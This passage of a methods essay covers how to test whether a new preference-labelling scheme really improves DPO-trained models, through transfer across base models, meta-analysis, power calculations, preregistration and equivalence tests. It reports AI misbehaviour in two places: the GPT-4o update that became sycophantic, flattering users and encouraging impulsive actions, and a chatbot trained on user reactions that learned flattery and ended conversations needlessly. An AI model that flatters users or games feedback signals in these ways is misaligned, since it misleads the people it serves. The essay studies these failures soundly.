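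Only one method, a majority vote, raised the average reward on all four datasets. Six public reward models score each pair of responses, and the method removes the pair if more than half of the models prefer the response that the label rejects. Yeh and Li then tested this method and a second one, which keeps the 6,000 most complex prompts, with seven other algorithms and four other base models. The table shows how often each method still gave a higher average reward than the original data.

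| Setting | Majority vote | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original (Llama-3-8B with DPO) | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Seven other algorithms | 26 of 28 | 22 of 28 |
| Four other base models | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Both methods carried over to new algorithms better than to new base models. But all the runs with new algorithms used Llama-3-8B, the model Yeh and Li had used to pick the two methods. The counts also don't show how large each gain was, so the next table gives the change in average reward compared with the majority vote.

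| Base model | Anthropic-HH | PKU-SafeRLHF | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (original) | +1.29 | +2.16 | +0.14 | +0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.09 | +2.65 | +0.11 | −0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | +1.42 | +1.43 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| phi-2 | +0.66 | +1.63 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +1.42 | +2.71 | +0.05 | −0.12 |

The vote helped every model on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, which both contain many harmful requests. On HelpSteer2 it helped Llama-3-8B, but the other four models lost 0.15 on average. A team that tested only Llama-3-8B would have adopted the vote for HelpSteer2 as well. Yeh and Li report one score per setting and no spread across seeds, so the small changes in the last two columns may be retraining noise.

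The large gains probably don't come from better labels alone. When Yeh and Li swapped the labels of the flagged pairs instead of removing them, the average reward fell on three of the four datasets. They also read 50 of the flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings and vague questions. The vote works partly as a prompt filter, so its benefit will depend on how many bad prompts a dataset contains. The reward model that scored the results may also share some preferences with the six used to clean the data.

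### Predicting a large model from a small one

The most thorough evidence on model size is about pretraining data, the text a language model first learns from, rather than feedback. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three seeds. They checked how often the collection that scored better at a small size also scored better at 1 billion parameters, using the average of ten multiple-choice tests. The collection that scored better at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion in about 80% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Eight methods that extrapolated a trend from several sizes did no better for the same compute.

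That 80% is an average over 300 pairs, and some of the collections differ widely in quality. Two annotation schemes that produce a 54% win are close in quality, so a small experiment would probably pick the better one less than 80% of the time. Accuracy also depends on the test. Small models could predict the winner on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with about 100,000 times less compute than the full-sized runs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than guessing until the compute was close to that of the full-sized runs.

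Small models predicted larger models' results better on some tests when Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability the small model gave to the correct answer, instead of whether it got the answer right. On two coding tests, this raised the share of correct predictions from about chance to 80%. The probability of the correct answer can rise even when a model is too small to solve the problem.

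A small experiment can also mislead because of its training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a text collection, one with more of the duplicates removed. A slight increase in the learning rate changed which version was better. They explain this with an approximation for a single training step:

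change in test loss ≈ −η·a + ½·η²·b

The test loss measures the model's error, so lower is better. Here η is the learning rate, a is how strongly the step points towards a lower loss, and b is how sharply the loss curves back up. Suppose one dataset has a = 1 and b = 10, and another has a = 0.9 and b = 4. At a learning rate of 0.01, the loss falls by 0.0095 with the first dataset and 0.0088 with the second. At 0.1, it falls by 0.05 with the first and 0.07 with the second, so the second dataset is now better.

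They propose using a very low learning rate in the small runs, so that the first term determines the ranking. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between the small models and fully tuned models with 1 billion parameters to above 0.95. Lowering the learning rate may help less with DPO, which normally uses a low one already.

The closest 2026 studies of later training stages vary the examples or the algorithm, not the preference labels. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares seven recipes for selecting the examples a model learns to imitate, first at 1.5 billion parameters and then at 7 billion. Of the 21 pairs of recipes, 17 kept the same order at both sizes, and the two worst recipes stayed at the bottom. But one recipe that led another by 4.3 points on the small model trailed it by 1.1 on the large one. The top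 three recipes on the large model were within 0.2 points of each other, although they had differed by up to 5.9 points on the small one.

The ranking of training algorithms can change much more with model size. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. The table gives accuracy on new problems of the same kind for five methods: imitating correct solutions, DPO and three DPO variants.

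| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

Nine of the ten possible pairs switched order. Much of this seems to come from formatting. SimPO leads imitation by 9.4 points on the larger model, but by only about 0.6 when the marking program accepts answers in other formats. The larger models were also trained with LoRA, though this made little difference in a check at 3 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter results have no usable estimate of retraining noise because a software fault made runs with different seeds identical.

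Li also tested how far the differences carried over to other prompts. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K, but only 0.5 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and about 0.5 points on three tests of general reasoning. A team could see a large gain on prompts that resemble its training data and almost none elsewhere.

### Why several base models support a wider claim

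Retraining with another seed shows only whether a result would recur with the same base model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared how often 150 models with 1 billion parameters failed to refuse. They attribute 49% of the variation to the pretraining data recipe, 32% to the base model within a recipe and 19% to the post-training seed, all with wide margins of error.

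Assuming that a result from one base model holds for all of them is an example of the fixed-effect fallacy, which *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) traces to a 1973 paper on language experiments. If a researcher picks a few nouns and a few verbs and finds that people do better with the nouns, the result may be statistically significant and still be true only of those words.

If a team uses B base models and trains S pairs of models (one per arm) from each, the variance of its average gain is

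τ²/B + σ²/(B·S)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true gain between base models, and σ is the standard deviation of the measured gain between pairs trained from the same base model. More seeds shrink only the second term. If σ is 3.3 points, the standard error worked out earlier for single models, and τ is 2 points, ten pairs from one base model give a standard error of 2.3 points. Two pairs from each of five base models take the same number of runs and give 1.4. By the same logic, the seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters in the toxicity study by Ali and colleagues support a broader claim than seven seeds of one model would have.

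A random-effects average combines results of this kind. It comes from medicine, where researchers use it to pool trials of the same treatment. As Riley, Higgins and Deeks explain in *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* (2011), a fixed-effect average assumes that the treatment has one true effect and that results differ only by chance. A random-effects average allows the true effect to differ from trial to trial. For a labelling team, each base model plays the part of a trial:

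1. Estimate the gain and its standard error for each base model.
2. Estimate τ² from how much the gains vary beyond what their standard errors would produce.
3. Average the gains, giving each a weight of 1/(standard error² + τ²).

Suppose the new labels win 58%, 55%, 54%, 53% and 50% of comparisons on five base models, each with a standard error of 2 points. The variance of the five results is 8.5. Chance accounts for 4 of that, so τ² is 4.5 and τ is about 2.1 points.

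| What the team wants to know | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The win rate, if it is the same for every base model | 54% | 52.2% to 55.8% |
| The average win rate across base models like these | 54% | 50.4% to 57.6% |
| The win rate for the next base model | 54% | 47.1% to 60.9% |

The last row, a prediction interval, is the one that matters to a team about to train a new model. The new labels help on average, but they could still hurt the next model. Riley and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 trials of hospital rehabilitation for older patients, where the treatment worked on average but the prediction interval included harm. They also checked 44 medical reviews that used random-effects averages, and none correctly described the result as an average effect.

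The method needs more than a couple of base models. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, warn that two or three studies give a very poor estimate of τ. With two studies, one standard method multiplies the standard error by 12.7 instead of 1.96, which usually makes the interval too wide to be useful. The base models also have to resemble the one the team cares about, and five open models with up to 8 billion parameters are a poor sample of what a large company will train next year.

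### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A company can avoid some of these problems by testing its real model on real users. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users seemed to like the update, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of launch.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

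Before the launch, most of the offline tests looked good, as did an A/B test, which compared users given the new version with users of the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI went ahead with the launch because of the users' response.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

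This is weak evidence that the thumbs-up data caused the problem. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and its account includes no results from retraining the model with each change left out in turn. It's much stronger evidence that an A/B test can favour a model whose behaviour the company considers unacceptable. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such behaviour even when the A/B results are good, and to adding tests for sycophancy.

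### What a user experiment can measure

If a company randomly assigns enough users to the two groups in an A/B test, the groups will be nearly alike, so a clear difference in how they respond must come from the model. The users also ask their own questions, so the test covers both realistic prompts and realistic users.

But the test compares only two finished models, so it can't identify which of several training changes made the difference. It also measures only what the company records during the test. A thumbs-up count won't show whether a user who enjoys being agreed with today makes a worse decision next month as a result.

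User reactions are also rare, so these tests have to be large. If 2% of answers get a thumbs-up, a team needs about 315,000 answers per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.1%. It needs more if the same people rate many answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test on this scale, with at least a million prompts per arm. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would leave a "love" reaction on a message. They then compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions trained with a moderate or heavy weight on this reward. Users left more love reactions when the weight was heavier, as the offline scores had predicted. But the chatbot also began to end conversations unnecessarily, especially in the heavily weighted version.

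*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later report on another production chatbot, suggests why. According to the report, users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common. Users also tended to skip the rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and to reward the final answer, which led the reward model to score wordy answers above useful questions. Some uses, such as romantic role-play, also had a different ratio of positive to negative ratings from others, so the reward model could predict ratings well from the type of conversation rather than the quality of the answer.

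In a small study, the same user signals had agreed well with the developers' ordinary reward model on which versions of the chatbot were better. But the developers judged the signals unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, and now use them only as extra scores for ranking candidate responses. A measure that works for comparing models that haven't trained on it can still fail once developers train a model to maximise it.

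The team with the 54% win is better placed than OpenAI was, because its new labels come from 5-point ratings, not user reactions. Neither of its models was trained on thumbs-up data, so a higher thumbs-up rate for the new model would be fairly independent evidence. But annotators and users may both prefer agreeable answers, so the team should test directly whether the new model is more agreeable, for example by telling each model that a correct answer is wrong and counting how often it gives in.

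## An experiment that would settle the question

The team with the 54% win could have tested most of the other explanations in one experiment, planned before it collected any labels. The design below compares the same two schemes, pairwise choices and 5-point ratings converted into preference pairs, and again trains with DPO. Its numbers are chosen to give a good chance of detecting a true win rate of 54%.

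### Labelling and training

The team first needs both kinds of label for the same responses, from comparable people:

1. Gather 15,000 training prompts and have the starting model write two responses to each.
2. Recruit all the annotators from one pool, and assign each person at random either to make choices or to give ratings. Train and pay both groups in the same way.
3. Have each group label the responses to every prompt, dividing the work at random within the group. Raters see one response at a time.
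4. Convert the ratings into pairs and drop the ties. If a third of the pairs tie, 10,000 remain. Draw 10,000 at random from the pairs labelled by choice, so that the two arms are volume-matched.

Another option is to have every annotator use both schemes. *PREFAB* (2026), a study of how people record their emotions during a game, had each participant use three annotation methods, in an order balanced across participants. This keeps differences between people from skewing the comparison, but the first labels would influence the second, as they probably did in HelpSteer2-Preference, so separate groups are safer here.

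The experiment has six arms:

| Arm | Training data | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Old scheme | 10,000 pairs labelled by choice | 11 |
| New scheme | 10,000 pairs labelled by ratings | 11 |
| Shared pairs, old labels | Pairs with a winner under both schemes, labelled by choice | 4 |
| Shared pairs, new labels | The same pairs, labelled by ratings | 4 |
| Cost-matched | The cheaper scheme, with as many pairs as the other scheme's 10,000 would pay for | 4 |
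| Placebo | The old scheme's pairs with random winners | 4 |

The first two arms give the main result, and the others help to explain it. Four runs per arm can detect only differences of about 5 points or more. If the schemes differ a lot in price and the budget decision depends on it, the cost-matched arm should have eleven runs too. Its extra prompts should be drawn at random from the same source as the other prompts.

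Each scheme gets the same number of trial runs to find good settings, scored on a separate set of prompts. After that, only the data and the seed change. For example, in *FREA* (2026), a chemistry study, seven groups of training runs shared a starting point, optimiser settings, a seed and 6,250 training steps, and differed only in their preference pairs. Because it used only one seed, the study could not measure how much results vary when training is repeated with different seeds.

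The team should also repeat the first two arms on at least four other base models, with three runs each. The labels will suit these models slightly less well, because the models didn't write the responses, but that affects both arms.

### Judging the models

Before training, the team sets aside 2,000 test prompts from recent user conversations and removes any that closely resemble a training prompt. It pairs each of the eleven new-scheme models with an old-scheme model, and all 22 models answer every prompt.

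Human judges decide the main result. Each prompt goes to one judge, who sees the answers from one of the eleven pairs of models in random order and picks the better one, so each pair gets about 182 prompts. None of the judges should have labelled the training data. At the prices Lambert gives, 2,000 choices would cost from $2,000 to somewhat over $20,000. An AI judge would be far cheaper, but one that is right 80% of the time would shrink a 4-point lead to 2.4 points. Detecting the smaller lead takes nearly three times as much data, even if the AI judge is unbiased.

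The judges must not know which scheme produced which answer. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), human annotators compared two responses without seeing model names, training methods or automatic scores.

The team should take four other measurements:

- Ratings. A different group of people rates single answers to 500 of the prompts. The resulting win rate will have an interval of about ±4 points, enough to reveal a large reversal between formats.
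- AI judges. Three judges, unrelated to any model that wrote or labelled training data, compare all 22,000 pairs of answers in both orders.
- Capability. Tests with known answers cover knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.
- Safety. The tests cover harmful requests, needless refusals and whether the model abandons a correct answer when a user objects.

For the capability tests, the number of questions depends on how often two models disagree. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives the formula

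n = (1.645 + 0.84)² · d / m²

where d is the share of questions that exactly one of the models gets right, and m is the margin. If the models disagree on 10% of questions and the team wants to rule out a loss of 2 points, it needs about 1,550 questions. The paper uses this formula to show that two equally good models differ by less than the margin in either direction. For that purpose it gives only about 60% power, not the intended 80%, because the result has to pass a test on each side. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 corrects this and raises the number to about 2,140. A team that cares only about losses can use the original formula. Neither figure allows for retraining noise.

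Official guidance supports several of these steps. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the three stages in NIST's January 2026 draft on automated benchmark tests: choosing what to measure, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft. It was published by NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It advises evaluators to score every model's outputs with the same criteria and graders, and to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. This guidance is for people testing finished models, so a team comparing training data has to add the repeated training runs itself.

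### What to decide in advance

A team that chooses its main outcome after seeing the results can nearly always find one that favours the new scheme. To prevent this, it can preregister the experiment, which means publishing or timestamping the plan before training starts. The plan should fix at least five things:

- The main outcome is the share of the 2,000 human choices that the new scheme wins in the volume-matched comparison.
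- The smallest worthwhile gain is 4 points. At 54%, the new model wins 8 more prompts in every 100 than it loses. Whether that repays the cost of switching is a business judgement, separate from what the experiment can detect.
- The exclusions cover annotators who fail attention checks and runs that stop because of a hardware fault. The team keeps runs that finish with a bad score, because occasional failures may be an effect of the scheme.
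- The stopping rule is eleven runs per arm, 2,000 choices and one analysis. A team that tests for significance halfway through and again at the end, at the 5% level each time, has about an 8% chance of a false positive.
- The interpretation says what the team will conclude from each result, including a win under choices and a loss under ratings.

Some recent AI studies have published plans of this kind. The registration files for *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026), a study of language models that repeat rejected suggestions, state the main outcome, seeds, unit of analysis, exclusions, test, stopping rule and budget. One file is timestamped 38 seconds before the first paid model call. This proves the order, but a team should also disclose any earlier pilots. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) fixed four possible interpretations, including one for data too weak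 to give an answer, before training any of its DPO models.

Preregistration also makes it harder to describe a partial success as a full one. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* set a target for how often a model should reason in English when told to. Reinforcement learning raised the rate by 9.1 percentage points, and the researchers reported a real gain that fell short of their target.

*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) registered a rule that any recorded deviation from the plan makes every claim "descriptive only", and applied it to its own results. That seems too strict for a minor problem such as a corrupted file. Reporting the planned analysis beside the changed one would usually be enough.

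### A model of where the differences come from

The main result is a simple average of human choices. A mixed model can help to explain it by estimating several sources of variation at once. Some of its effects are fixed quantities, and others are random draws whose spread the model estimates. The probability that the new scheme's answer wins is

logistic( β + γ·o + uₓ + v_b + w_s + z_j + e_xs )

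| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| β | The scheme: how strongly people prefer the new one, on average |
| γ·o | Position: o is ½ if the new scheme's answer comes first and −½ if it comes second |
| uₓ | The prompt: how much prompt x favours the new scheme |
| v_b | The base model: how much more the new scheme helps base model b than the average one |
| w_s | The seeds: the luck of the two training runs in pair s |
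| z_j | The judge: how much more judge j favours the new scheme than people do |
| e_xs | The answers: the luck of the particular answers that pair s gave to prompt x |

Every term concerns the difference between the two schemes. A prompt that is equally hard for both models has no effect, because both answer it. Setting z_j to zero for people makes β measure human preference. For each AI judge, z_j estimates the judge's differential error. The term e_xs is needed because several judges see the same two answers, so their verdicts aren't independent.

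The prompt, seed and answer terms are random effects. The judges and base models are better treated as fixed effects, because a few examples of each give only a very imprecise estimate of how much they vary. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) shows this with simulated ratings from three or four versions of each factor. The estimated variance between models was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

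In lme4, a widely used statistics package, the model is

`glmer(new_wins ~ order + judge + base + (1|prompt) + (1|run_pair) + (1|prompt:run_pair), family = binomial)`

The base-model effects must sum to zero so that the intercept is β. On a prompt where all the other terms are zero, β = 0.16 gives a 54% win rate. If uₓ has a standard deviation of 1.5, the same β gives about 53% on average, because prompts that strongly favour one side pull the average towards 50%. The team should therefore report the average predicted win rate as well as β.

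The model treats each AI judge's bias as a constant shift, so z_j will poorly describe a bias that varies, such as favouring the new scheme only on long answers. This is one reason to base the main result on people's choices.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of a longer report, recommends mixed models as a promising approach that few AI evaluators use. NIST applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks and often got more precise estimates than with simpler methods. NIST's analysis separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A labelling team using mixed models also has to include terms for seeds and base models.

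### Resampling runs as well as prompts

The team can calculate the interval for the win rate with a bootstrap that resamples training runs as well as prompts. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) developed a method for this in *The MultiBERTs*, using 25 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, trained from different seeds.

For the AI judges' verdicts, where every pair of models answered every prompt, the steps are:

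1. Draw eleven pairs of models from the original eleven, allowing repeats.
2. Draw 2,000 prompts from the original 2,000, again allowing repeats, and use this set for every pair drawn.
3. Average the verdicts.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

The human choices need to be resampled differently because each pair of models got its own prompts. The team resamples the pairs and keeps each pair's roughly 182 prompts with it. Differences between pairs already include the random variation from the prompts, so resampling the prompts too would count that variation twice.

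Many papers still redraw only the prompts. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, bases its intervals on 10,000 redraws of the prompts. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) measured the effect of this in simulations with large retraining noise. When the runs were not redrawn, intervals that should have contained the true difference 95% of the time contained it only about 53% of the time, regardless of the number of runs. Redrawing runs and test items together raised this to 84% with two runs per method and to 94–95% with five to eight. When retraining noise was small, redrawing both made the intervals somewhat too wide.

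### How many prompts and runs

With S runs per arm, a retraining spread of σ points in each arm and one choice on each of n prompts, the variance of the win rate in squared percentage points is

2σ²/S + 10,000 · p(1 − p)/n

For an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gain at the 5% level, the standard error can be at most 4 / (1.96 + 0.84), or 1.43 points, which means a variance of at most 2.04. At a win rate of 54%, sampling 2,000 prompts contributes 1.24 of that, leaving just under 0.80 for retraining. If σ is 2 points, retraining contributes 8/S, so ten runs per arm are slightly too few and eleven are enough.

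With 805 prompts, the prompts alone contribute a variance of 3.09, which is already too much. Extra runs can't fix this because they reduce only the first term. Even with unlimited runs, the team would need about 1,220 prompts.

That conclusion depends on having one verdict per prompt. If all the pairs answer every prompt and someone judges every comparison, the random variation in individual answers averages out. The last column below is for this case, and again assumes that the new model's chance of winning has a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts.

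| Test prompts | Runs per arm, one verdict per prompt | Runs per arm, every pair judged on every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 805 | Impossible | 11 |
| 1,500 | 21 | 7 |
| 2,000 | 11 | 6 |
| 3,000 | 7 | 5 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 4 |

So 805 prompts could be enough, but only with nearly 9,000 verdicts. Collecting that many from people is expensive, and if the team used an AI judge, it would have to correct for bias. Some evidence suggests that averaging helps this much. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that random variation among a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, pairing the results and averaging over repeated answers cut the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Those tests have known answers, so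 the gain may differ for preferences.

The retraining spread is the least certain input. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) reports standard deviations of 2.3 points on one task and 1.6 on another across eight DPO runs, which fits the 2-point assumption. Some published spreads are much smaller, but if the spread were 3.1 points, as in the Gemma-2B experiment by Oh and colleagues, the team would need 25 runs per arm.

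Teams usually estimate the spread from a pilot, but a small pilot often underestimates it. Knopov and Shvai tested this on 1,000 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. They simulated pilots with five runs per method, used each to plan a full experiment with a target power of 80%, and found that two-thirds of those experiments were too small. The actual power was 60% to 66%. Planning with the upper end of an 80% confidence bound on the variance raised the power to about 80%, but required about 50% more runs. If the labelling team's pilot gave a spread of 2 points, the team would plan for 2.6 points under this rule, which requires 18 runs per arm.

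The calculation also makes several simplifications:

- It treats the spread as known when the team analyses the results. If the interval rests only on the eleven pairs' separate win rates, power falls to about 73%, and it takes about 15 runs per arm to restore it.
- It covers one base model. If the true gain varies by 2 points between base models, testing five of them adds 0.8 to the variance, and 2,000 prompts are no longer quite enough. With 3,000, the team would need 20 runs per arm, four for each base model.
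- It assumes that the prompts are independent, and that one round of labelling represents the scheme. Training some runs on labels from one half of the annotators and some on labels from the other half would give a rough check on the labelling.

### Reporting a null result

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the schemes are equally good. If the team's original experiment, with one model per arm, had given a win rate of exactly 50%, its 90% interval would have run from 44.5% to 55.5%, which includes both a worthwhile gain and an equally large loss.

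An equivalence test reverses the question. The team sets a margin in advance, here 4 points either side of 50%, and claims practical equivalence only if the whole 90% interval falls inside it. The 90% interval is the right one because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. With eleven runs per arm, 2,000 prompts and the planned standard error, the possible reports look like this:

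| Measured win rate | Interval | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 51.2% to 56.8% (95%) | The new scheme is better, though the gain may be under 4 points |
| 52% | 49.7% to 54.3% (90%) | Inconclusive |
| 50.5% | 48.2% to 52.8% (90%) | Any difference is smaller than 4 points |

If the schemes are equal, this design has about a 77% chance of showing it. A team that only wants to rule out a 4-point gain has about an 88% chance of doing so.

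Yuan's preregistered DPO experiment used an equivalence test to check whether training had damaged three skills. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter model with eight seeds and set the margin at 5 points in advance. To pass, a task needed at least seven of the eight runs inside the margin, along with two 90% intervals, one based on the runs and one on the test items. Extracting details from financial filings passed, with an average loss of 0.6 points. Writing structured commands lost 3.5 points on average but failed because its item-based interval was too wide. Sorting requests into categories lost 30 points. Yuan also fixed the scoring rule in advance, and the choice of rule made a large difference. Partway through training, extraction accuracy was 62% when the scorer required an exact match and 99% when it accepted "1" for "Item 1".

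Tight margins take many runs. Knopov and Shvai's formula for the number of runs per arm is

S ≥ 2σ² · (1.645 + 1.28)² / margin²

for an 80% chance of success when the methods are equal. On a fixed set of prompts with a 2-point spread, their small-sample version gives about six runs for a 4-point margin, 18 for 2 points and 70 for 1 point. They developed it after a comparison with two runs per method failed to show equivalence. With that much retraining noise, two runs had only about a 3% chance of success, and twelve would have been necessary.

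A team can't choose the margin after the experiment by finding the smallest one that fits the data, because every result would then pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports such margins, but as "exclusion bounds", meaning that the data rule out anything larger. If a bound is larger than a worthwhile effect, the paper treats the result as inconclusive. In *MoE-Sieve* (2026), a noisy test failed even though the measured difference was small. With eight pairs of runs, two training methods differed by 0.3 points on one task, but the interval ran from −2.0 to 2.6, which crossed the 2-point margin.

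### Smaller budgets

The 22 main runs would take about 350 node-hours for a 70-billion-parameter model, at the 16 node-hours per run reported for HelpSteer2-Preference. A team without that much compute can still learn something if it makes a weaker claim.

| What the team does | What it can claim |
|---|---|
| Collects 1,200 human choices between its two existing models | Whether people prefer the new model, but not whether the labels are the reason |
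| Also retrains the old scheme twice | Whether the lead is larger than the differences between three identical runs |
| Trains three models per arm and collects 2,000 choices | Whether the new scheme gives this base model a gain of about 6 points or more |
| Runs the full design on a much smaller model | Whether the new scheme helps that model, with a larger one still to test |
| Relabels the shared pairs without training anything | How often the schemes disagree, but not which one trains a better assistant |

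As long as the starting model stays the same, the team can reuse the eleven old-scheme models from the full design as the baseline for the next scheme it wants to try. That comparison would use new test prompts and need only half as many main runs.
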